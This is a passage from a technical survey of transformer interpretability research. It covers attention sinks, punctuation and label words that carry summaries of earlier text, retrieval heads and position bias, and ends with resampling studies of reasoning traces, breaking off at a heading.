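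The value matrix of layer 1 discards the first entry and reverses the sign of the second. SEP therefore passes on (0, 100), while a number passes on (0, 1). After the layer adds these outputs to the initial vectors, the tokens 2 and 6 have a second entry of 99, and all other tokens have a second entry of 0.

In layer 2, the last token scores each token by multiplying their second entries, in the simplest version of the construction. The score is 99 × 99 = 9,801 for 2 and 6 and zero for the rest. Softmax divides the attention equally between the two tagged tokens, and the value matrix passes on only their first entries:

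$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 6 = 4$$

The tag has to be large enough for the numbers in the list. With $s = 20$, the last token would attend to 9 instead of SEP, because 55 is more than 20. It would get no tag, its scores in layer 2 would all be about zero, and the output would be 4.2, the average of all five first entries. (That this is close to 4 is an accident.) The theorem avoids the problem by letting $s$ grow without limit, in which case the output tends to the correct average for any list:

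$$f(x) \to \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}x_i \quad\text{as } s\to\infty$$

Here $t$ is the position of SEP and $T$ is the length of the list.

SEP contributes no number to the answer, but the model can't get the right answer without it. Its value vector is also a hundred times as long as a number's, whereas the resting-place account predicts that it would be shorter.

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues shows that weights they chose solve the averaging task using this mechanism. Although they describe it as proof that averaging requires the mechanism, it doesn't rule out other solutions or show that training would find this one. Their NeurIPS version partly fills this gap with a minimal problem in which the mechanism emerges during training.

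### Pruning as a test of the tag

Pruning shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50% with Wanda, SparseGPT and OATS. Wanda and SparseGPT keep only a sparse set of weights. OATS also adds a low-rank matrix, which can represent a few directions shared by many weights. The tag construction needs only a few such directions, so OATS should preserve it better than the other two methods.

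The attention maps fit this expectation. In one head of layer 2, the sinks remained after OATS compression but disappeared when the researchers deleted the low-rank part of that layer's query, key and value matrices. In a head of layer 36, the models pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT lacked a sink that both the original model and the OATS version had.

They then tested the three compressed models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. A model has to keep these examples apart, and tags could help it do that. Without examples, the three models scored about the same. The advantage of OATS grew with the number of examples, while the SparseGPT model didn't improve with examples.

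The similar scores without examples make it less likely that OATS did less damage overall. But the three methods change weights throughout the model, and the low-rank matrices could preserve other things that help a model learn from examples, such as heads that copy earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues showed that sinks were missing from individual heads, but did not restore those sinks alone to see whether the scores recovered. The experiment therefore gives causal evidence about low-rank weights, but only indirect evidence about sinks or tags.

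### What a probe can read from a sink

If sinks pass on a summary of the text, their hidden states should reveal its topic. Ruscio and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. They used 64 Wikipedia excerpts on four topics, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. At the most attended positions in Qwen-2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy was 21.9%. The highest accuracies, about 40%, came from positions in Mistral-7B that received less than 1% of the attention.

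The paper concludes that sinks stabilise the model and don't gather content. Its exact accuracies need some caution because the test used only 64 excerpts. An accuracy of 21.9% means 14 correct answers, two fewer than expected from guessing. Elsewhere, the paper reports accuracies of 31% to 37% at sink positions, including 31% for BOS at the start of texts in Llama-3.2-1B. BOS has the same hidden state in every text at that position, so it can't contain information about the topic. Accuracies slightly above 30% may therefore mean very little in this test.

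A larger limitation is that the causal mask prevents the first token from containing anything about the text after it, so low accuracy there is almost inevitable. A sink at token 1,120 could contain information from more than a thousand earlier tokens, and this probe result doesn't show whether it does. The nearest test moved BOS to index 8, where accuracy was 37% in Llama and 34% in Mistral, but only eight tokens came before it.

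Ruscio and colleagues also found that attention heads can pass on the identity of the sink token. They ran Qwen-2.5-3B on 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and measured head outputs at index 64. The identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the output's main direction in two heads of layer 5, but only 17% in a third head.

The rest of the prompt never changed, so only the first token could cause any variation in the output. The test shows that the token's identity affects the output, but not that this effect is large compared with the effect of changing other text. The value vectors in these heads evidently aren't all zero or all the same, which counts against the views that attending to the first token adds nothing or that it only adds a constant.

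In models whose input always starts with BOS, the same mechanism would produce a constant. Consistent with this, the heads that attended most to the first token had more similar outputs across texts than the heads that attended least to it. Their average cosine similarity was 0.66 versus 0.14 in Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.49 versus 0.06 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen, which has no BOS, the outputs of the heads that attended most to the first token were no more consistent than those of the other heads.

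If a middle sink passes on its identity in the same way, a line break acting as a sink could give later tokens a different tag than a digit would. The experiment covered only the first position, where the hidden state depends only on the token itself. In the middle, the preceding text could also affect what the sink passes on.

### When a head can turn itself down

The resting-place account implies that sinks should fade if heads get another way to output little. Gated attention provides one. After a head computes its output $o_i$, the model multiplies each entry by a number between 0 and 1:

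$$\tilde o_i = \sigma(W_g x_i)\odot o_i$$

The matrix $W_g$ is learned, so the gate can reduce each head's output by a different amount for each token. In the example at the start of this section, a gate of 0.2 would reduce the content word's contribution from 2.0 to 0.4 without any sink.

Qiu and colleagues trained models with such gates in 2025. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), giving each head its own gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate score, activations also fell, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. This fits the resting-place account, because a shared gate can't turn off one head while leaving another on.

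The result is harder to explain if sinks exist mainly to supply a constant. A gate only multiplies, so it can't add a missing vector to the attention output. The gated model might get its constants from another component, such as the feed-forward blocks, but the constant-bias account alone doesn't explain why the sink shrinks.

Other changes to the softmax show that the need to put attention somewhere affects the model during training. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, in which the weights don't have to sum to 1, and found no sinks. Kim and colleagues compared training with a similar function, Softpick, with switching to it after training. Replacing softmax with Softpick in an already trained Qwen model reduced the attention to the eight most attended tokens by only 1.7%. In a model trained with Softpick, that attention was 24 times lower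 than in a comparable softmax model. The Qwen model's queries and keys already produced high scores for the sink, and changing the function didn't change them.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* concludes that any change that lets a head attend less removes the sink. The learned sink number in gpt-oss is a counterexample. It takes up attention and has no value vector, so it should be an ideal place for a head to put attention it doesn't need. Yet in the trial that *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports, the first token remained a sink in several heads, and perplexity didn't consistently improve.

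One possible reason is that the number is the same for every token that attends, while a real sink's score depends on the query, so a head can turn itself off more selectively by using a real token. Another possible reason, which follows the constant-bias account, is that the first token supplies a vector that these heads need. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

Mid-sequence sinks also survive gating, but they are weaker. With gating, the EOS token that Kim and colleagues inserted was still usually the strongest sink, but the attention it received halfway through a text fell from 0.199 to 0.055. A gate can apparently replace much of the original attention.

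The remaining attention fits the tag account, since marking the tokens after a document boundary would be useful with or without a gate. But a reduced need for somewhere to put excess attention would also leave a weaker sink in the same position, so the location alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether such sinks affect the attention output. In models trained with EOS between documents, they excluded the first token and compared the remaining sinks' columns with the main pattern of variation across tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was only 0.184 in the ungated model, but in both models it was about 30 times what random directions would give. Removing the part that matched the sinks weakened the main pattern by 12% to 14%.

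Tokens that attend strongly to an EOS sink have something in common in their outputs. They may share a tag from the sink, or the sink may have reduced the contributions of all other tokens by a similar factor. Comparing the value vectors of several EOS tokens in one text would help to decide between these explanations, because EOS tokens can give separate documents different tags only if their value vectors differ.

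## Punctuation and label words that carry a summary of earlier text

Some high-attention tokens pass on information about the text before them, such as whether a reviewer liked a film, and not just a constant or a tag. Later tokens can get this information from these tokens' hidden states instead of from the original words. Commas and full stops often work this way, and so do some ordinary words, including the labels in a prompt with worked examples.

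### The two-step route

Suppose a story opens with "John hates parties, and avoids them", then says that Mary loves parties, mentions an invitation to a gala, and ends with "John feels very". To predict "nervous", the model has to move information from "hates" to the final token. A head at the final token could attend to "hates" directly. Alternatively, a head in an early layer can copy the information into the hidden state of the comma after "parties", and a head in a later layer can copy it from there to the final token.

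Leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward blocks, the two routes contribute

$$\text{direct: } a_{Tj}\,B x_j \qquad\qquad \text{through the comma: } a_{Tc}\,a_{cj}\,B A x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of "hates", $c$ is the comma, $T$ is the final token, and $A$ and $B$ are the matrices that the early and late heads apply to what they copy. If the attention weight from the comma to "hates" is 0.5 and the weight from the final token to the comma is 0.4, the product is 0.2. If the weight from the final token directly to "hates" is only 0.05, the route through the comma contributes about four times as much as the direct route, provided that $A$ doesn't shrink the vector. The late head's attention map would show a high weight on the comma and a low weight on "hates", although the useful information in the comma came from "hates".

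The causal mask makes the end of a clause a convenient place to store such information, but it can't be the only reason models store it there. Qin and Van Durme (2023), in *NUGGET*, trained a network to rebuild or translate a text from the vectors of only a tenth of its tokens. The encoder had no causal mask, so any token could have stored any part of the text. The network still learned to keep mostly commas, full stops, conjunctions and prepositions, and it could rebuild the text almost word for word. When the researchers gave the decoder just one of the kept tokens, that token mainly helped with the text before it. They suggest that predicting the end of a segment requires understanding the segment.

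### Content that a token acquires

Summary tokens are hard to classify by content or position alone because they have acquired content, which comes from earlier text rather than from the token's identity. The commas after "John loves parties" and "John hates parties" are the same token at the same index, but their acquired content differs, so they can push the prediction in opposite directions.

A token's identity and position still help determine where the summary is stored. A comma can't summarise a clause that comes after it, and some heads seem to favour punctuation. But the comma's effect on the prediction depends on the information it has acquired from earlier text. By contrast, context helps determine whether the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B becomes a sink, but once it does, it passes on nearly the same vector in every text.

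### Sentiment stored at commas and names

The story about John comes from a task that Tigges and colleagues studied in Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model they found that could do it. Some heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about the relevant person. Heads that attended to these phrases tended to write to the second "John" and to "feels", and later heads used those two tokens to make the prediction. The information could therefore pass through two summary tokens in a row.

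To compare the commas with the words before them, the researchers replaced value vectors with ones from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't simply attend to other tokens. The outcome was the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous":

| Value vectors replaced | Change in the score difference |
|---|---|
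| Whole phrases, including commas | −75% |
| Words before the commas only | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

Two commas thus had about as much influence as all the words that they summarised. The balance also changed with distance. In a version with full stops after the phrases, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each one and compared the effect of replacing the full stops with that of replacing the phrases:

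| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

This could mean that models rely more on summaries in long texts, but the ratio could also have risen because the phrases lost influence while the full stops kept theirs.

The researchers then tested the model on real film reviews. They had identified a direction in the hidden states that separates positive from negative text (the sentiment direction), and they deleted each hidden state's component along it. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

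| Intervention | Drop in score difference | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random directions at every token | Under 1% | Under 1 |
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 18 |
| Replace each comma's state with the average comma state | 17% | 19 |

Removing the direction at commas alone accounted for 18 of the 38 points, hence the claim that nearly half of the effect depended on commas. Measured by the score difference, their share was only a quarter (18 of 71). That is still a lot for tokens with no sentiment of their own, especially since the experiment included every comma, not just those at the end of an opinion. Replacing the whole comma state hurt performance about as much as removing this one direction, so sentiment was probably most of what the commas contributed to this task.

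### Label words in prompts with worked examples

A few-shot prompt shows a model some solved examples before the real question, such as several film reviews, each followed by "Sentiment: Positive" or "Sentiment: Negative". Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that the label words collect information about their examples in early layers, and that the final token takes this information from them in later layers. They tested this in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and in GPT-J, on four classification tasks covering sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions.

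To test the collecting step, they set the attention weights from the label words to all earlier tokens to zero. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's predictions considerably, while doing it in the last five had hardly any effect. For one news article, the five most likely next tokens were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After blocking in the early layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" was still the most likely of the permitted labels, but the model no longer seemed to be predicting a label.

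The lack of effect in the last five layers is a weak comparison, because anything a label word collects there has almost no layers left in which to reach the final token. Blocking the attention of randomly chosen non-label words in the early layers is a better comparison, and it had little effect. Results were similar when the labels had nothing to do with the meaning of the categories.

The evidence for the later step is weaker, since Wang and colleagues didn't block attention from the final token to the label words. They measured how well this attention predicted the model's answer, and in the deep layers the score approached 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model might attend to "Positive" because it has already computed that answer.

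Multiplying the attention to each label word by a learned factor also raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, so attention to label words can change the model's answer. But the factors may only have corrected a preference for certain labels, which the model could have whether or not the label words contain summaries.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating acquired content. They processed the examples normally, then discarded everything except the hidden states of the label words and of format words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The comparisons included the same words as plain text, without the examples around them:

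| What remains of the examples | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.90% | 56.82% |
| Format and label words as text | 38.77% | 40.83% |
| States of format and label words | 45.04% | 55.59% |
| States of format words and random other words | 39.96% | 31.51% |
| The same, best of 20 random selections | 41.72% | 52.34% |

The second and third rows contain the same words, but only the states in the third row could acquire content from the examples. That content added about 6 points in GPT2-XL and 15 in GPT-J. Some of it may have been in the format words, because label words alone weren't enough for the task. The last row suggests that label words aren't unique, since a well-chosen set of other words came within about 3 points of them in GPT-J.

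### Full stops and question marks, layer by layer

Chauhan and colleagues tested punctuation in three small models that they had fine-tuned on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round.", and asks a question to be answered true, false or unknown. The researchers set hidden states to zero, one layer at a time. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if the model can no longer answer correctly when all full stops and question marks are zeroed there, and sufficient if the model still answers correctly when everything else is zeroed.

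In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in layers 7 to 11 of 12. In a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, it was both in only the first of 24 layers. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both necessary and sufficient in any layer.

The question mark's position explains part of the GPT-2 result. It is the last token of the puzzle, and if the model produces its answer there, that token must contain the answer by the final layers. Consistent with this, the question mark alone was enough in layers 7 to 11. Any word in its place would probably have been enough too.

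The results for full stops are more relevant to summaries, but they are mixed. In GPT-2, full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. In layer 7, they were sufficient by themselves, which Chauhan and colleagues interpret as a transfer from the full stops to the question mark. This is puzzling, because a full stop before the question can't contain information about it. Unless the prompts also had a full stop after the question, the model must have reached high accuracy without information about the question.

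A swap experiment provides clearer evidence. The researchers replaced the state of the first full stop in one puzzle, for example after "Dave is nice", with the state of the first full stop in another, after "Ben is purple". They then asked the model whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek's answer matched the fact from the other puzzle about 20% of the time for swaps at most layers, but about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, and was very small in Gemma.

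The short peak fits the two-step route. Before layer 4, the transplanted full stop may not yet contain the fact, and later layers can still add the original fact to it. After layer 4, other tokens may already have received the information. Swapping the words before the full stop had a strong effect in the earliest layers, but this effect fell sharply at about the depth where the full stop's effect peaked. In Gemma, those words lost their effect too, so their information presumably moved to tokens other than the first full stop.

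### Deleting punctuation, or keeping little else

If models store summaries at punctuation marks, deleting the marks should lower their scores. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested this in four models. Scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on a general knowledge exam, but by 2.9 to 5.1 points on a test that scatters facts through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The larger losses in long texts fit the distance effect that Tigges and colleagues found.

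Still, deletion removes sentence boundaries as well as the places where summaries might be stored, and a model might store a summary at another word instead. The researchers also had GPT-4o delete only the function words and punctuation it judged unnecessary. On the long-text test, Mistral-7B scored 31.2% after this careful deletion and 31.4% after they removed all punctuation and common function words. If the loss came mainly from missing summaries, the careful deletion should have lowered the score less than the full deletion did.

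The opposite approach keeps the punctuation and discards most of the other words. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) noticed that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave commas and full stops a large share of its attention in a maths problem. They then let each token attend only to the first few tokens, earlier separators and the most recent tokens. A distant clause could then affect a new token only through a separator or a chain of neighbouring tokens. On a set of maths problems, this more than halved Llama-3-8B's cache of keys and values, with comparable performance.

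Chen and colleagues conclude that separators contain compressed versions of their segments. The high attention that prompted the idea isn't evidence for this, since sinks also receive high attention. The model's performance is better evidence, but the recent tokens may have included the whole problem the model was solving, so the separators may only have had to summarise the worked examples before it. Keeping an equal number of randomly chosen distant tokens instead of the separators would show how much the separators contribute.

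They also trained models with this restriction from the start. One needed 28% less computation than a standard model to reach the same training loss. These models can get information from distant text only through the few tokens they can still attend to, so their success shows that separators can work as summaries, but ordinary models may not use them that way to the same extent.

### What the hidden state of a full stop contains

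More recent work has examined how much text a single full stop can store. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, took the hidden state of the full stop after a short list or sentence in seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and Llama-3.1-8b. They trained a separate decoder to reproduce the preceding words from that one vector, and counted only exact matches:

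| Text before the full stop | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|
| Sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" | 100% in every model and tested layer |
| Lists of three to five nouns | Typically above 85% |
| Sentences with varied and more complex grammar | Typically above 50% |

The states therefore contain both the words and their order. To find out how, McCoy and colleagues approximated each state as a sum of parts, each combining a word with its place in the sequence. They could make the decoder output the sentence with a different noun by subtracting the old noun's part and adding the new one's. Describing a word's place by its position from the start and end of the sentence worked much better than describing it by grammatical role, so the full stop seems to record mainly word order.

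But McCoy and colleagues note that the new decoder's ability to reproduce the sentences doesn't establish whether the language model uses the same information. The decoder scored perfectly even in the first layer, so one round of attention was enough for it to recover a whole simple sentence. Recoverable text may therefore be common among tokens, including ones that matter little. McCoy and colleagues later edited hidden states in one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, and changed its answers in the intended way about 90% of the time. Those edits covered many tokens and layers at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the full stop.

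Full stops may not be the best place to look for stored text. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a similar decoder on texts such as stories and textbook-style passages, then applied it to fragments of Wikipedia articles. Earlier words were easiest to recover from determiners, such as "the", and from punctuation. Nouns were among the hardest. Qin and Van Durme's network, however, rarely selected "the", which made up 5.2% of all tokens but only 0.7% of those it kept. Evidently, a token can contain a lot of earlier text even if a network rarely selects it to store that text.

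### Telling a summary token from a sink

An attention map doesn't show whether a comma summarises a clause or absorbs spare attention. Three measurements help, though some give stronger evidence than others.

| Measurement | Typical sink | Summary token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value length | Small | Large |
| Recovering earlier text from the hidden state | May succeed or fail | Succeeds |
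| Swapping in the state of the same mark from another text | Little change | The answer follows the other text |

The length of the value vector is the easiest property to check. In the story task, the commas still stood out after Tigges and colleagues weighted attention by this length. If a token's value vector in a head is short, the head probably does not take a summary from that token. A long vector is ambiguous, because a sink that supplies a constant bias can also have one. Measuring how much the value vector varies between texts is therefore a better test. A sink's value vector may be long on average but deviates little from that average, whereas a summary depends on the deviations.

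Recovering text from the hidden state shows what information is available there, but reveals little about what the model does with it. If a good decoder can't recover the text, that can rule out a summary.

The swap comes closest to a direct test, because it changes only the content the mark has acquired and keeps its identity and position the same. Zeroing the state would work less well, since zeroing a sink also disrupts the model by shifting attention to other tokens. Replacing the state with an average over many texts has the same advantage as a swap, because it keeps what is constant across texts but removes a summary of the current one. In the film reviews, this replacement at commas lowered accuracy by 19 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced only the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their average, nothing changed.

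A swap should cover several layers, because a swap at only one layer could easily miss the peak in the DeepSeek model. The test should also swap words inside the clause for comparison. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of design, scoring interventions on the tokens that close a fact, expression or query separately from interventions on the tokens inside it.

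### Whether one delimiter can be both

It is easy to support the claim that punctuation in general serves as both sink and summary, but harder to show that a single full stop does both. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop in a text is a sink, while later ones lack its massive activations and can carry summaries.

Massive activations make this difficult within a single layer. They shrink the rest of the normalised hidden state by a factor of a few hundred, so a head has almost no access to any summary stored there. A trained decoder could still recover that summary. McCoy and colleagues rescaled each entry of the hidden state separately to keep unusually large ones from dominating, whereas the model's own normalisation divides all the entries by the same number. The model's heads may therefore be unable to read text that the decoder can recover from a full stop with massive activations.

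A token could carry a summary in some layers and act as a sink in others. The secondary sinks in DeepSeek-14B look like ordinary tokens until layer 22, so a line break that becomes one has 21 layers to collect a summary and pass it on first. A token could also do both in the same layer if it has no massive activations, as with commas in GPT-2. One head's value matrix might shrink the comma's state to almost nothing while another head's preserves the sentiment in it.

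*Attention Sinks* provides the most direct basis for claiming that a single token both acts as an attention sink and passes on a summary. It finds that the tags from punctuation sinks can be used to tell whether a statement is true. If this information comes from the sink's value vector, the sink is also passing on a summary, but the information could instead come from the other tokens that each later token attends to.

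None of these experiments tests both roles on the same token. One could do so by choosing a full stop that receives more than 0.3 of the average attention in one head and has a short value vector there, then swapping its state with that of a full stop at the same index in another text. If that head's output stayed the same while the model's answer changed to fit the other text, the full stop would be a sink in that head and a summary token elsewhere in the model.

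## Facts and reasoning steps that later text draws on

A model can attend directly to earlier tokens instead of relying on the summary of preceding text that a full stop can store. When a long document ends with a question about an access code on its third page, a few attention heads attend to the code's tokens and copy them into the answer. Late steps in a model's written-out reasoning can also draw on much earlier steps.

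### How a head finds and copies a fact

Suppose the document contains "The access code is 7QX2" and each character of the code is one token. The model can copy the code as follows:

1. Heads in the early layers write information about the preceding words into the hidden state at "7". That state now holds both the character and the fact that it follows "access code is".
2. At the end of the text, the final token's hidden state contains what the question asks for. In a later layer, a retrieval head computes a query from it that matches the key at "7" far better than the other keys.
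3. Softmax gives "7" most of the head's attention, so the head's output is close to the value vector of "7". Adding this output to the final token's hidden state makes "7" the most likely next token.
4. The model writes "7", which becomes the new final token. The key at "Q" contains the information that "7" came just before it, so the head now attends to "Q". The process repeats until the code is complete.

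The fourth step resembles what an induction head does, which is to continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to that B and predicts B again. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, distinguishes retrieval heads from induction heads because a retrieval head finds a distant passage that answers a question, which needn't involve repetition.

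Rotary encodings rotate queries and keys further apart as distance grows, which could disturb the match in step 2, but some pairs of dimensions rotate much more slowly than others. With 128 dimensions per head and a rotary base of 500,000, the fastest pair makes more than 600 full turns over 4,000 tokens, while the slowest 16 pairs each turn by about 12 degrees or less. Bayram found that setting the 32 slowest dimensions to zero in the retrieval heads reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18, whereas zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 0.98. These heads therefore seem to find a fact mainly through dimensions in which distance hardly matters.

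### What happens without these heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* introduced the standard experiment in 2024. The researchers inserted a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asked the model for it. They then scored each head by the share of the needle that it copied:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{all needle tokens}}$$

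Each model was run on about 600 such tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% never copied anything.

Researchers can test whether a model needs a head by masking it, which removes its contribution. Masking the 50 best-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, models often recalled part of the needle, such as the advice to eat a sandwich but not the name of the park. With more heads masked, they made up answers.

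Even unmasked models sometimes made up an answer. When they did, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as the resting-place account of sinks predicts for heads that find no match.

Bayram repeated the test in 2026 with a random five-character code as the needle. In OLMo-2-7B, masking 87 of the 1,024 heads reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. But which heads count as retrieval heads depends on the detector. When Bayram compared two detectors in Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads selected by at least one were selected by both.

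The set of active heads also changes from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, identified the retrieving heads separately at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads retrieved at each step, and 238 retrieved at least once. Masking the heads identified at each step lowered accuracy far more than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores. The comparison favours the step-specific heads, because Lin and colleagues selected them for attending to the token that the model was about to copy.

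Their figures suggest that the active heads mostly rotate within a larger fixed pool, although they argue that the heads don't simply do this. They measured the overlap between each step's active heads and the 100 heads with the best average scores, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.124. With only 13 active heads, it would be about 0.13 even if the pool contained all of them. On average, about 12 of the 13 came from the pool.

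Needle tests may miss heads that matter in less artificial tasks. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the copying criterion can overlook heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases a passage. *MuDAF* (2025) reports that when a model answered questions about several documents, masking heads found with needle tests changed its answers less than masking heads found on that task. *DySCO* (2026) instead selects heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the context in realistic tasks.

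### The same passage in different places

A passage can contain the right answer and still receive less attention than an irrelevant one, because attention also depends on a passage's position. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Found in the Middle*. They gave Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer, and examined cases in which that document was tenth and the model answered incorrectly.

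Attention formed a U shape when averaged over layers, heads and each document's tokens. Documents at the start and end received more attention than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them. Relevance still had an effect, since the document in tenth position received more attention when it contained the answer than when it was a random document put there by shuffling.

The model also tended to use the documents it attended to most. In 74% of the cases, the document whose wording best matched the answer was in the half of the documents that received more attention. This correlation doesn't show that attention caused the use, because position could separately affect both.

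To separate relevance from position, Hsieh and colleagues assume that the attention to document $x$ in place $k$ is a sum:

$$\text{Attn}(x,k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise. They then put the same dummy document in each place in turn and measure the attention it receives. Its relevance is constant, so differences between places reflect the bias. Subtracting the dummy's attention from the real document's removes the bias:

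$$\text{Attn}(x,k) - \text{Attn}(\text{dummy},k) \approx \text{rel}(x) - \text{rel}(\text{dummy})$$

In this invented example, the subtraction reverses the ranking:

| Document | Attention | Dummy in the same place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| In the middle | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The document at the start receives two and a half times as much attention as the one in the middle, but most of that attention comes from its position. Once the dummy's attention is subtracted, the middle document ranks slightly higher.

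Subtraction assumes that position adds to attention. If position multiplied attention, one would have to divide instead, and the results would be 1.25 and 2.4. Both methods favour the middle document here, but they would disagree if that document received 0.10 of the attention, since the difference would be 0.05 and the ratio 2. Hsieh and colleagues tested both forms and found they fitted almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.76 for addition and 0.75 for multiplication.

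The calibrated scores identified the relevant document much more often. When that document was in the middle of 20, it ranked in the top three by raw attention in 21% of cases, only slightly more than the 15% expected by chance. It ranked in the top three by calibrated score in 68% of cases. This model's attention therefore did contain information about relevance, but position obscured it.

Hsieh and colleagues then redistributed attention among the documents according to their calibrated scores. This improved accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle, across two models and two sets of questions. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed only the attention, not the documents or their order. The method needs an extra run of the model for each position. The researchers also note that a preference for the start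 and end could be useful in some tasks.

Newer models find an isolated fact at any depth, at least in moderately long texts. Bayram's tests placed the code at depths from 10% to 90% in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and the unmasked OLMo-2, released in 2024, recalled it every time. The position bias may remain, because a relevant enough document can overcome it. In the example above, the bias differs by 0.19 between the two places, so a document in the middle still gets more attention if its relevance is higher by more than that. The relevance of a random code in an old novel may easily exceed this difference, while that of one of 20 similar documents may not. Measuring the attention a dummy document gets at several depths would test for the bias directly.

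### Resampling a reasoning trace

Retrieval heads also matter when a model writes out its reasoning. In the 2024 experiments, masking them hardly affected Mistral-7B's direct answers but clearly reduced its accuracy when it reasoned step by step, because it missed information in the question. Later steps in a long reasoning trace also draw on text the model wrote earlier.

*Thought Anchors* examines which sentences of a trace matter most. In the version of June 2025, the main model is DeepSeek-14B, in whose traces Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks. The researchers chose 10 problems from the MATH dataset that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the sentences into eight types, including:

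| Type | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | "So, 6×65536=393216" | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | "Each digit represents a power of 16." | 20.1% |
| Plan generation | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." | 15.5% |
| Uncertainty management | "There's a discrepancy here." | 14.0% |

To measure a sentence's influence on the answer, the researchers had the model continue the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote something else in its place. If the replacement means the same as the original, the comparison reveals little, so they kept only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a separate model. They then compared the two distributions of final answers:

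$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

$P(a)$ is the share of continuations that end in answer $a$ when the sentence is left out, and $Q(a)$ is the share when it is included. If including the sentence raises the correct answer's share from 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers the only other answer's share from 0.7 to 0.2, the measure is 0.58. It is zero if the shares stay the same.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The model eventually reaches this answer because of sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal instead and has the largest influence of any sentence in the trace.

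An older method, which interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer, doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model has a better plan by then but hasn't carried it out. Across the full set of traces, computations looked most important when measured by forced answers, whereas plans and expressions of uncertainty looked more important when measured by resampling. The computations may be necessary, but the model would usually produce them anyway once it has settled on a plan.

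Resampling gave similar results on the same 10 problems in a smaller model, DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.1-8B. Resampling estimates are noisy when few replacements differ in meaning from the original. Ten problems in one subject are also a narrow basis for claims about reasoning in general.

### Receiver heads

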